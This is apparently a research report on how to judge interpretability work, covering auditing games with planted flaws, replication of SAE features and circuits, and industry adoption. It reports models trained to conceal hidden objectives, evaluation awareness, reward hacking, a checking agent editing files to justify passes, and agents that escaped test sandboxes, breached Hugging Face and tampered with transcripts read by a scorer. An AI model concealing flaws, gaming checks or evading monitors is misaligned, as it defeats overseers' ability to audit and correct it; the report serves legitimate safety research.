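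Testing two tools on the same models makes the comparison more precise, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both. But a tool's benefit also varies between models. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours planted in one base model. The NLA result comes from a single model organism. More runs would give a more exact success rate for that model but would not show how well the method works on others. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models and one blue team, said these were too few to estimate detection rates.

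In AuditBench, the agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others in almost none. With chat alone, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but almost never found the bias against AI regulation in the version described above. This clustering makes ρ high and limits what a game can measure. The most informative models are those whose behaviour agents find in only some runs, because no tool can improve much on 60 out of 64, and if every tool scores zero, the game can't show which is closest to working.

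### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planting a flaw in a model can leave clues that a natural flaw would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Simple methods can then reveal what the training was about.

The clues can show up in a model's outputs too. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had this model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it. A flaw that emerged gradually from trillions of words of ordinary training might not show up in the outputs this way.

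The hidden-objective model has a similar weakness. Sam Marks, the study's lead author, acknowledges in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that anyone who finds one of the fictional documents immediately understands most of what is going on.

A planted flaw can also be too weak to test a tool fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a second AuditBench set, based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. If an agent fails on one of the other six, there may have been little to find, so the tool may not be at fault. This shows why researchers should check every model organism before using it to score tools, though it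 doesn't undermine AuditBench's main results, which used Llama.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether tools that had helped in auditing games also helped with behaviours nobody had planted. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to test what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30.

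An AI agent then had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than it did from the conversation alone, and this held for agents from three companies. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

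This is a serious warning for anyone who relies on scores from auditing games, but the two tests differ in their task as well as in whether the flaw was natural. An auditor has to come up with the right hypothesis, while the agent in this test already had one and had to judge it. NLAs could be good for suggesting hypotheses but poor for checking them. A fairer comparison would use the same test for planted and natural flaws.

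### When models hide their flaws better

A tool that succeeds in one auditing game may fail when the model hides its flaw better. In the original hidden-objective study, the model revealed something about reward-model bias in 1.2% of samples when it was made to write the user's messages, and in 11.4% when it was made to continue a text about "the assistant". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the model using Llama and trained it harder against confessing, and both rates fell to almost zero. One SAE feature still activated when the model acted on its biases, but the study did not include an auditing game, so it could not show whether the feature would have led anyone to the hidden objective.

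AuditBench shows the same pattern across many models. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The interpretability tools in this benchmark helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, even though looking inside a model should in theory help most when what it says is unreliable.

Finding a flaw that the model does not hide is only a first step. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

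### Making the games harder to win by accident

Some of these problems are straightforward to fix. Researchers can plant each flaw in several ways, include harmless models, tune their tools on one set of models and score them on another, and publish results for each model as well as the average. They can also have a new red team build models after the tools are final, which makes it harder to tailor a tool to the test.

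*Pando* (2026) addresses the subtler problem that a tool may work only by getting the model to talk about its flaw. It trains models to answer yes or no according to a secret rule about ten fields in a table. Agents must then predict a model's answers to new questions. They all see the same ten example questions and answers, but some also see what an interpretability tool shows for those examples, so any advantage these agents have must come from the model's internals. This design makes the test less realistic, since such a rule is much simpler than a motive to deceive.

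Marks proposes testing agents on flaws that were discovered only after a model's release. An agent could investigate Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes cheated on coding tasks, or the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. Its score would be the share of known problems it found. Marks wants success on a suite of such tests to become a shared measure of progress in auditing, but the researcher Richard Ngo opposes this.

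Testing agents on flaws that arose naturally in released models brings other difficulties. A newer agent may have been trained on reports of GPT-4o's sycophancy, and would then be recalling the answer instead of finding it. For the NLA experiment, Fraser-Taliente's team chose an agent without knowledge of the original game, and tests on released models would need the same precaution. Outside researchers would also need access to model internals that companies keep private. The list of known flaws includes only what users and developers noticed, so an agent could find all of them and still miss a flaw that stayed hidden from everyone.

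## How often findings replicate

Anthropic's success with natural language autoencoders came from one team working on one model organism. Many interpretability findings rest on similarly narrow evidence, so a funder needs to know how often other researchers can replicate them. Citation counts don't measure this, because findings that fail to replicate can be cited at least as often as sound ones.

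### Four ways to check a circuit

"Replication" can refer to several checks. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reproducing a finding means running the same analysis on the same data. Testing its robustness means running other reasonable analyses on the same data, and replicating it means testing the same question on new data. Interpretability researchers also need to know whether a finding generalises to other models.

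Wang and colleagues identified a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 for the Mary-and-John task. A researcher would reproduce this finding by running the original code on the original prompts and getting the same faithfulness score, 87%. To test its robustness, the researcher could keep the prompts but change how the code removes components, then check whether the same heads still matter. A replication would need the same model, new prompts and, ideally, new code.

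To test whether the finding generalises, the researcher would look for the circuit in another model, such as Llama. Llama has different heads in different places, so the researcher must first decide what would count as the same circuit.

A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, rerunning code that has a bug will produce the same wrong number, and a claim about a circuit in GPT-2 can be true even if the circuit doesn't appear in Llama.

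### Rerunning the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code. Ten were published projects with code written by people. An AI agent produced the other twenty: ten attempts to repeat a known result, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, and ten investigations of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

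A second AI agent checked the research against a list of yes-or-no items in three groups. The coherence items cover whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the researchers reported their uncertainty. The reproducibility items cover whether the code runs and calculates what it should, and whether a fresh run gives results within 5% of the originals. The agent doing the fresh run could not see the original report, so it could not copy the answers. The generalisability items cover whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model or on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

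Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. This does not mean that nine in ten findings were wrong. Ten reproducibility items applied to nearly every project, and a project with an independent 78% chance of passing each one would pass all ten only 8% of the time. The scoring was also strict, because a project passed an item only if it passed all three of the agent's checks.

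Many of the items have little to do with whether a conclusion is true. A project can fail one because its code repeats a calculation, or because a block of code crashed before the AI researcher fixed it. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the rerun found a similar circuit, but the correlation used to judge the circuit was 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The AI researcher had calculated the reported figure on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The project rightly failed the item, but the full data supported the circuit slightly better than the report did.

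Other failures do undermine the conclusion. In one attempt at the Mary-and-John task, the AI researcher reported strong support for its proposed circuit, but the circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly favored the wrong name.

The human-written projects did only a little better overall than the AI-written ones:

| | AI: known results | AI: open questions | Human-written |
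|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that reported uncertainty properly | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agreement between agent and human judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human check | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

If over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility item, at most two passed them all, so at least eight of the ten human-written projects failed one or more. The code for a published method of erasing concepts from a model lacked the scripts for two of the paper's experiments, and another project included a notebook that would not open. But ten projects, chosen by the team, are too few to estimate a failure rate for the field.

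Three members of the team also went through the checklist by hand. Overall, they agreed with the agent more than 80% of the time. Two judges who each passed 76% of items at random would agree about 64% of the time, so the agent did clearly better than chance. When the agent could read only the code or only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. Only one person judged each project, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

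The agent found 67 of the 87 problems the human judges found, plus 51 they missed. Some of the 51 are debatable, since the agent often counted repeated code as redundant where people did not. One of the 20 problems the agent missed was in a report that gave a neuron's effect on a single task as if it were the average over all tasks.

A human check took 2.2 hours on average. The agent usually took less than 30 minutes for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, so a funder could have it check every project. Someone would still need to review the results. In early trials the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access.

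### Features that change with the random seed

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its seed, the setting that determines the random numbers it starts training from.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while two much larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Earlier studies found over 90%, but with smaller SAEs of an older design.

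Some of the features that didn't match were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single SAE can therefore miss patterns that another run would find, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one SAE can't rule out that the model represents it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing:

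p = (other SAEs with a matching feature) ÷ 95

The average was about 0.75. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and around 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the SAEs were smaller and the team compared only decoder directions.

The unstable features rarely matched one by one, but as a group they covered much the same region of the model's activations in every run, so they were not pure noise. The researchers reproduced this pattern with artificial data, in which features that shared a two-dimensional space reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others nearly always did. When several sets of directions describe a region equally well, chance seems to determine which set an SAE learns.

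Deleting unstable features also did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to describe ordinary behaviour, but less so for an auditor looking for rare behaviours, because the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones.

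Researchers can increase stability by choosing a different SAE design, but the SAE may then capture less of the model's activations. With the older design, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but its explained variance was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the main design. Stability is still a useful check, because it collapsed when the team trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, even though features from such a model can get good descriptions.

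In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run, because training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and only 3% when 256 could. In the last case, most features had almost stopped activating. Six simple statistics separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 64-feature SAEs. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable.

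Two features can point in the same direction without doing the same job, because they may be active at different times. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in two models that process images. Li removed a feature, recorded the change δ in the model's output, then separately removed the matching feature from another SAE and recorded the change δ′. The two removals counted as equivalent if

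Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

which means that the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions. Matched features are therefore often real counterparts, but researchers need to test a particular pair before relying on it.

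### Circuits that change with the data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (connections in both circuits) ÷ (connections in either circuit)

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 of them have an index of 72 ÷ 128, or 0.56. The average index across three models and three simple language tasks was also 0.56 when the team repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of prompts and searched for the circuit again. The average was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones.

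Changing the settings could make a much bigger difference. For a task about comparing years, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a version of Llama. The circuits shared three connections, but each differed from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so a researcher could not use their error rates to choose between them.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 under 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published code. The settings included the methods for finding the circuit, removing components and scoring the result. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. One of the seven published search methods did not run at all, which is a failure of reproduction rather than robustness.

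Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act to explain how its system works. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and another third had at least 5,000, so a small circuit and a large one could not overlap much. Among circuits of equal size, the analyses still disagreed 27% of the time about whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time. The searches therefore found something real, but it was less definite than a published diagram of one circuit would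 suggest.

Better methods can reduce some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a modified search that found more consistent circuits across prompt samples without making them less faithful. Its experiments also suggest that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so researchers who mix templates may be averaging several mechanisms.

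Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Their own average of 0.56 would fail that standard. The proposal works only alongside a test of faithfulness, because a program that returned the same arbitrary circuit every time would score a perfect 1.

### When a finding should hold in other models

Before testing whether a circuit generalises to a new model, researchers need to say what they expect to stay the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five possibilities. Components in the new model might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in similar layers, connect to other components in the same way, or be arranged similarly in the space of the model's weights.

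Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment, using four sizes of Pythia with nine seeds of each. The heads emerged at around training step 1,000 in nearly every case, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in larger models. Their positions varied more, so a claim about when these heads develop would generalise better than one about where they are.

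Trott expects a mechanism to recur across models if it is simple and directly helps a model predict the next word. That is a good reason to expect heads like these in most language models, but a weaker reason to expect two different models to share a mechanism for deception.

The Pythia models also share a design and training data, so replicating a finding across them is an easy test. The stability predictor that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.82. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing, because one of the six statistics it uses varied far more in that model. Rescaling the statistics raised the score to 0.77, but the tests on Pythia had given no sign that rescaling was needed.

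The generalisability items that Bai's team used were lenient. The agent had three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one example was enough to pass. A stricter test would require researchers to state in advance which models they expect a finding to hold in and which they don't.

### What happened in the social sciences

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers checked published work in the social and behavioural sciences. Interpretability has had no comparable programme. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

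A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of papers replicated (95% interval: 43.8% to 54.7%), as did 55.1% of individual claims. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

The team also applied 12 other definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the new study's margin of error, so a finding could fail even if the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A funder who wants to track replication should therefore choose a definition before seeing any results.

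SCORE also tested reproduction and robustness. The Center for Open Science reports that researchers approximately reproduced 74% of 143 papers, and 91% of those that shared both data and code. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the original data however they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect 24% of the time, and found the opposite 2% of the time.

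At those rates, two analysts of the same paper would agree at least 61% of the time. In Mahale's study, two analyses agreed only 43% of the time on whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The comparison is rough, because Mahale ran every combination of settings, including some that few researchers would choose. Still, the circuit results were no more consistent, even though GPT-2, unlike people, is the same every time.

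A single replication can miss a real effect, and Tyner and colleagues point out that a successful one can repeat the original mistake. For example, if two interpretability teams remove components in the same misleading way, they may agree on the wrong circuit.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replications are expensive, so a funder might prefer to predict their results. SCORE collected human forecasts through prediction markets, where people traded on the outcomes, and through small groups that discussed each claim before estimating its chances of replicating. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares these forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.76. The markets classified 73% of the outcomes correctly and the groups 68%. With so few outcomes, an accuracy of 73% has a 95% interval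 of roughly 57% to 85%.

A separate test of forecasting had weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between prediction market prices and replication outcomes. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

Machines were at first worse at predicting which claims would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that SCORE's three AI systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to try, and scored their forecasts by the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always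 answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the second round, about 78% of the claims the teams rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the third round, the figures were 61% and 29%. That round covered only 41 claims, all from a different project on health behaviour, and the teams seem to have expected too many claims to replicate.

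Predicting which interpretability findings will replicate would be even harder at first, because there is no large set of past replications to learn from. Forecasts could still help a funder decide which findings to test first.

### How many findings a funder must test

Suppose a funder pays for ten replications and five succeed. A standard 95% interval for the true rate p, when a fraction s of n replications succeed, is

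(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With s = 0.5 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 24% to 76%. The funder could not tell a field in which a quarter of findings replicate from one in which three-quarters do.

Detecting progress takes far more replications. Suppose the true rate rises from 50% to 65%, and the funder wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of findings to test in each period is about

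(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives 170. The funder would need a project the size of SCORE before the change and another one after it. Stanford HAI's count of explainability papers for the whole of 2025 was only about two and a half times that number. Findings that depend on the same model or software also tend to succeed or fail together, so the funder would need even more of them. Only a very large improvement would be easy to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% would take fewer than 40 findings in each period.

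Reproduction takes much less work to track. Bai's human judges needed 3.35 hours for each human-written project, so checking 170 projects at that rate would take one person about 570 hours, or 14 weeks. A funder could therefore measure every few years whether published code runs and gives the reported numbers, but probably not whether the findings replicate.

### Safe claims and useless truths

Researchers can raise their replication rate by making safer claims. Suppose a laboratory's bold claims replicate 30% of the time and its safe ones 95% of the time. If half its claims are bold, its overall rate is 62.5%. If only a tenth are bold, the rate rises to 88.5%, although neither kind of claim has become more reliable. Making claims vaguer also raises the rate, because "the middle layers contribute to refusal" is much harder to refute than a list of 26 heads.

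The best replication rate is therefore not 100%, and Tyner and colleagues say nobody knows what it is. They note that researchers looking for discoveries should take risks and accept many false leads, while people who act on a finding need to be surer of it. Similarly, a developer who relies on a probe to block dangerous requests needs to be surer of it than a researcher deciding what to study next.

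A funder can make safe claims less rewarding by collecting forecasts before each replication. The field learns more when a finding replicates after experts gave it a 30% chance than after they gave it a 95% chance. The funder should also choose which claims to test, since researchers choosing for themselves will tend to offer their safest ones.

Even a surprising finding that replicates everywhere may not be useful. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for percent signs in both of their Pythia SAEs, with a highly accurate description each time. The feature is real and easy to confirm, but knowing about it does not help anyone decide whether a model is safe to release.

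## Use of interpretability in building and checking AI systems

Downstream adoption means that people who build, check, deploy or regulate AI systems use interpretability results. It is closer to what a safety funder wants than a high citation count or replication rate, because a developer who relies on a finding presumably has a reason to. But "use" can mean anything from trying a method for an afternoon to cancelling a release because of what it found, and outsiders often can't tell which.

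### What makes a finding actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Building a better SAE because of an earlier SAE paper therefore doesn't count. The change of research strategy that Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't count either, since it was mainly a decision about interpretability.

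They rate actionability on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions for changing a model. Validation is how good the evidence is that the action helps with something outside interpretability.

A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues was low on both concreteness and validation. It suggested that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored information, but it recommended no action. Other researchers later used this idea to edit facts inside models and tested the edits, so their work was high on both scales. A funder who rated the 2021 paper when it came out would have missed its eventual value. Research can also be concrete but unvalidated, such as a detailed but untried proposal for checking a scientific model.

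The criteria for validation depend on the kind of action. If the action changes a model, Orgad and colleagues want it compared with standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve". They also want evidence that the finding holds in other settings and that the change leaves unrelated abilities intact. If the action is a person's decision, such as a doctor's choice to trust a diagnosis, the test is whether people decide better or faster with the explanation. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that explanations do not reliably help. For regulators, the test is whether a method makes some form of oversight feasible, for instance by costing less than pausing a product.

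Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their successful cases are a small part of the literature. They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure is hard to interpret. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, and each had an 8% chance of objecting, about 22% of papers would be flagged. But people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is actionable, so the share of insufficiently actionable papers in the whole field could be much higher. And without figures from other years, the percentage can't show whether the field is improving.

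The definition also covers more than safety. The successes that Orgad and colleagues list include a robotics project that estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's behaviour and removed the harmful ones. The project matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the data. This is a practical benefit, but a funder who cares only about safety might give it no credit.

### Four levels of adoption

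The weakest evidence of adoption is that a developer has tried a tool. The evidence is stronger if the tool's results appear in a release assessment, such as the system card a developer publishes with a model. It is stronger still if the results change a decision, for example by leading the developer to remove training data or delay a release. The strongest evidence is a comparison showing that the outcome was better than it would have been without the tool.

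Cases do not always reach these levels in order. A developer can put a probe into a product without mentioning it in a system card, and a careful comparison can come before anyone uses the tool. The third level is also easy to claim too early. A team may cite an interpretability result to support a decision it had already made, which would not count as an action under the definition above.

### Anthropic's release assessments

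Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly reaches the second level. Suppressing that awareness raised misbehaviour from zero to about 8%. Orgad and colleagues list the study among their concrete and validated cases.

The study changed how much trust people should put in the original rate of zero. It is less clear whether it changed a decision, because Anthropic released the model. If a higher rate would have stopped the release, the study was a real check that the model passed. But outsiders do not know what rate the company would have considered too high, or what it would have done without the study.

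The 8% also came from counting bad actions in the usual behavioural tests, which interpretability made more informative but didn't replace. The method was simple too. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case study in which a simple difference between activations worked and ambitious reverse-engineering did not help. This kind of success supports funding simple tools that developers can use under time pressure, and gives much less support to the search for a complete account of how a model works.

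The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into readable text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

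The researchers checked this explanation in several ways. In one transcript, the model had answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. It still did so when they changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word alone had not caused the switch. Across five transcripts in five languages, the eventual language appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the model began writing in it. The faulty training examples are the best evidence, because anyone with access to the data can confirm them without trusting the NLA.

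This case comes closer to the third level, since the tool led people to search for a particular fault and find it. It does not reach the fourth, because the strange answers were visible without interpretability tools, and a simple search for training examples whose prompt and response were in different languages might have found the same fault. A comparison would have shown whether the NLA only saved time or found something that people would otherwise have missed.

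The same audit used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention in its answers. This could be more valuable, because behavioural tests provide little evidence of suspicions that a model doesn't express. It is also harder to verify, because Fraser-Taliente's team could not check directly what the model believed. They instead tested whether the readings changed as expected. NLA readings indicated awareness more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the team rewrote tests to be more realistic.

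These results suggest that the readings track something related to awareness, but a tool that responded only to artificial-sounding text would show the same pattern. In the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLAs also revealed unstated reasoning about grading in transcripts from the model's training. Using the tool again suggests that Anthropic found it worthwhile, and is better evidence of adoption than a single trial.

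Interpretability had a supporting role in all these cases. In the language-switching case, researchers noticed a problem in the model's behaviour, used the model's internals to form a hypothesis, and confirmed it by other means. A funder reading a system card should therefore check which conclusions the developer could still draw without the interpretability section.

### Probes in products

Probes have been used more in products than other interpretability tools. In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported that it had deployed probes in the public version of Gemini to detect misuse. Its researchers had tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs often failed when the input was much longer than the training examples. They got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model that also judged the request.

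In the same month, Anthropic described a defence against jailbreaks that combined probes with separate classifiers. A first check that used little computing power screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a check that used more. The full system used a fortieth of the computing power of the version Anthropic compared it with, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. Several changes contributed to the reduction in computing power, so it does not measure the value of the probes alone.

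Deploying a probe is a decision about a product, so these cases reach the third level or come close to it. The developers also measured the probes' accuracy and cost against other detectors, which provides some of the comparative evidence that the fourth level requires. But a safety funder cares most about how many harmful requests would have succeeded without the probes, and outsiders can't count those.

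Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a high score. The company found an internal signal that accompanies this cheating and says its probes are suitable for real-time detection at scale. This is a research result, so a funder would need separate evidence that a developer had started using the probes and had caught something with them.

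### Investigations after an incident

A serious incident gives developers an obvious reason to look inside a model. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation that followed. Staff from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

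The agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. An independent reading of the model's activations could have been especially useful here, since the agents were trying to tamper with the transcripts.

Henry reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page account. The investigators may still have examined the model's internals and described the work in other words or left it out. But METR also wrote that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers could not either, so the investigators could not run new experiments on that model.

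Lack of access may not have been the only obstacle. Henry notes that Google DeepMind's team had written in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, a description that fits this incident well. That investigators did not use interpretability is therefore evidence that the field was not ready for one of the cases where safety researchers most wanted its help. It is weaker evidence about what the same tools could do on a model that investigators could run.

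OpenAI's lesson from the incident concerned the models' written reasoning. The company said that the monitoring system it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is also a developer's claim about its own tool, but it is specific enough to test by running the monitor on the old transcripts mixed with transcripts of harmless work.

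OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. Earlier tests had missed them. In response, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This response is an example of the third level of adoption for behavioural evidence. Few interpretability results have led to such clearly documented changes.

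### Goodfire's work with OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, would assess its systems from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan for Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and check the models' alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

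Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's help to OpenAI but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The comparison with Apollo Research supports this. Apollo will assess specific claims, such as whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. Goodfire's job is closer to helping OpenAI build better models. That could do more for safety than an independent report, but it provides less independent evidence.

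OpenAI also had a commercial interest in interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition because the company thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

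When a company considers paying more than $5 billion for an interpretability firm, the price reflects hopes about future products, talented staff and what rivals might do, as well as results so far. The arrangement belongs at the first level until Goodfire or OpenAI reports that the work found or changed something.

### Why adoption can mislead

Developers choose which results to publish. If a company uses a tool in 20 investigations, learns something useful in two, and publishes only those two, the tool appears to work every time. Anthropic states that it has already used NLAs to improve Claude's safety, and the language-switching case makes this believable, but readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how often NLAs did not help. Anthropic also benefits if NLAs appear useful, because its researchers invented them and its reputation depends partly on safety.

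Outsiders can rarely check these claims, because most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that companies often keep the internals of the most powerful models private, and these models cause the most concern. Open models allow better checks. Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory that publishes its training data and code, describes how Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Another team could repeat that work, but not the audit of Opus 4.6.

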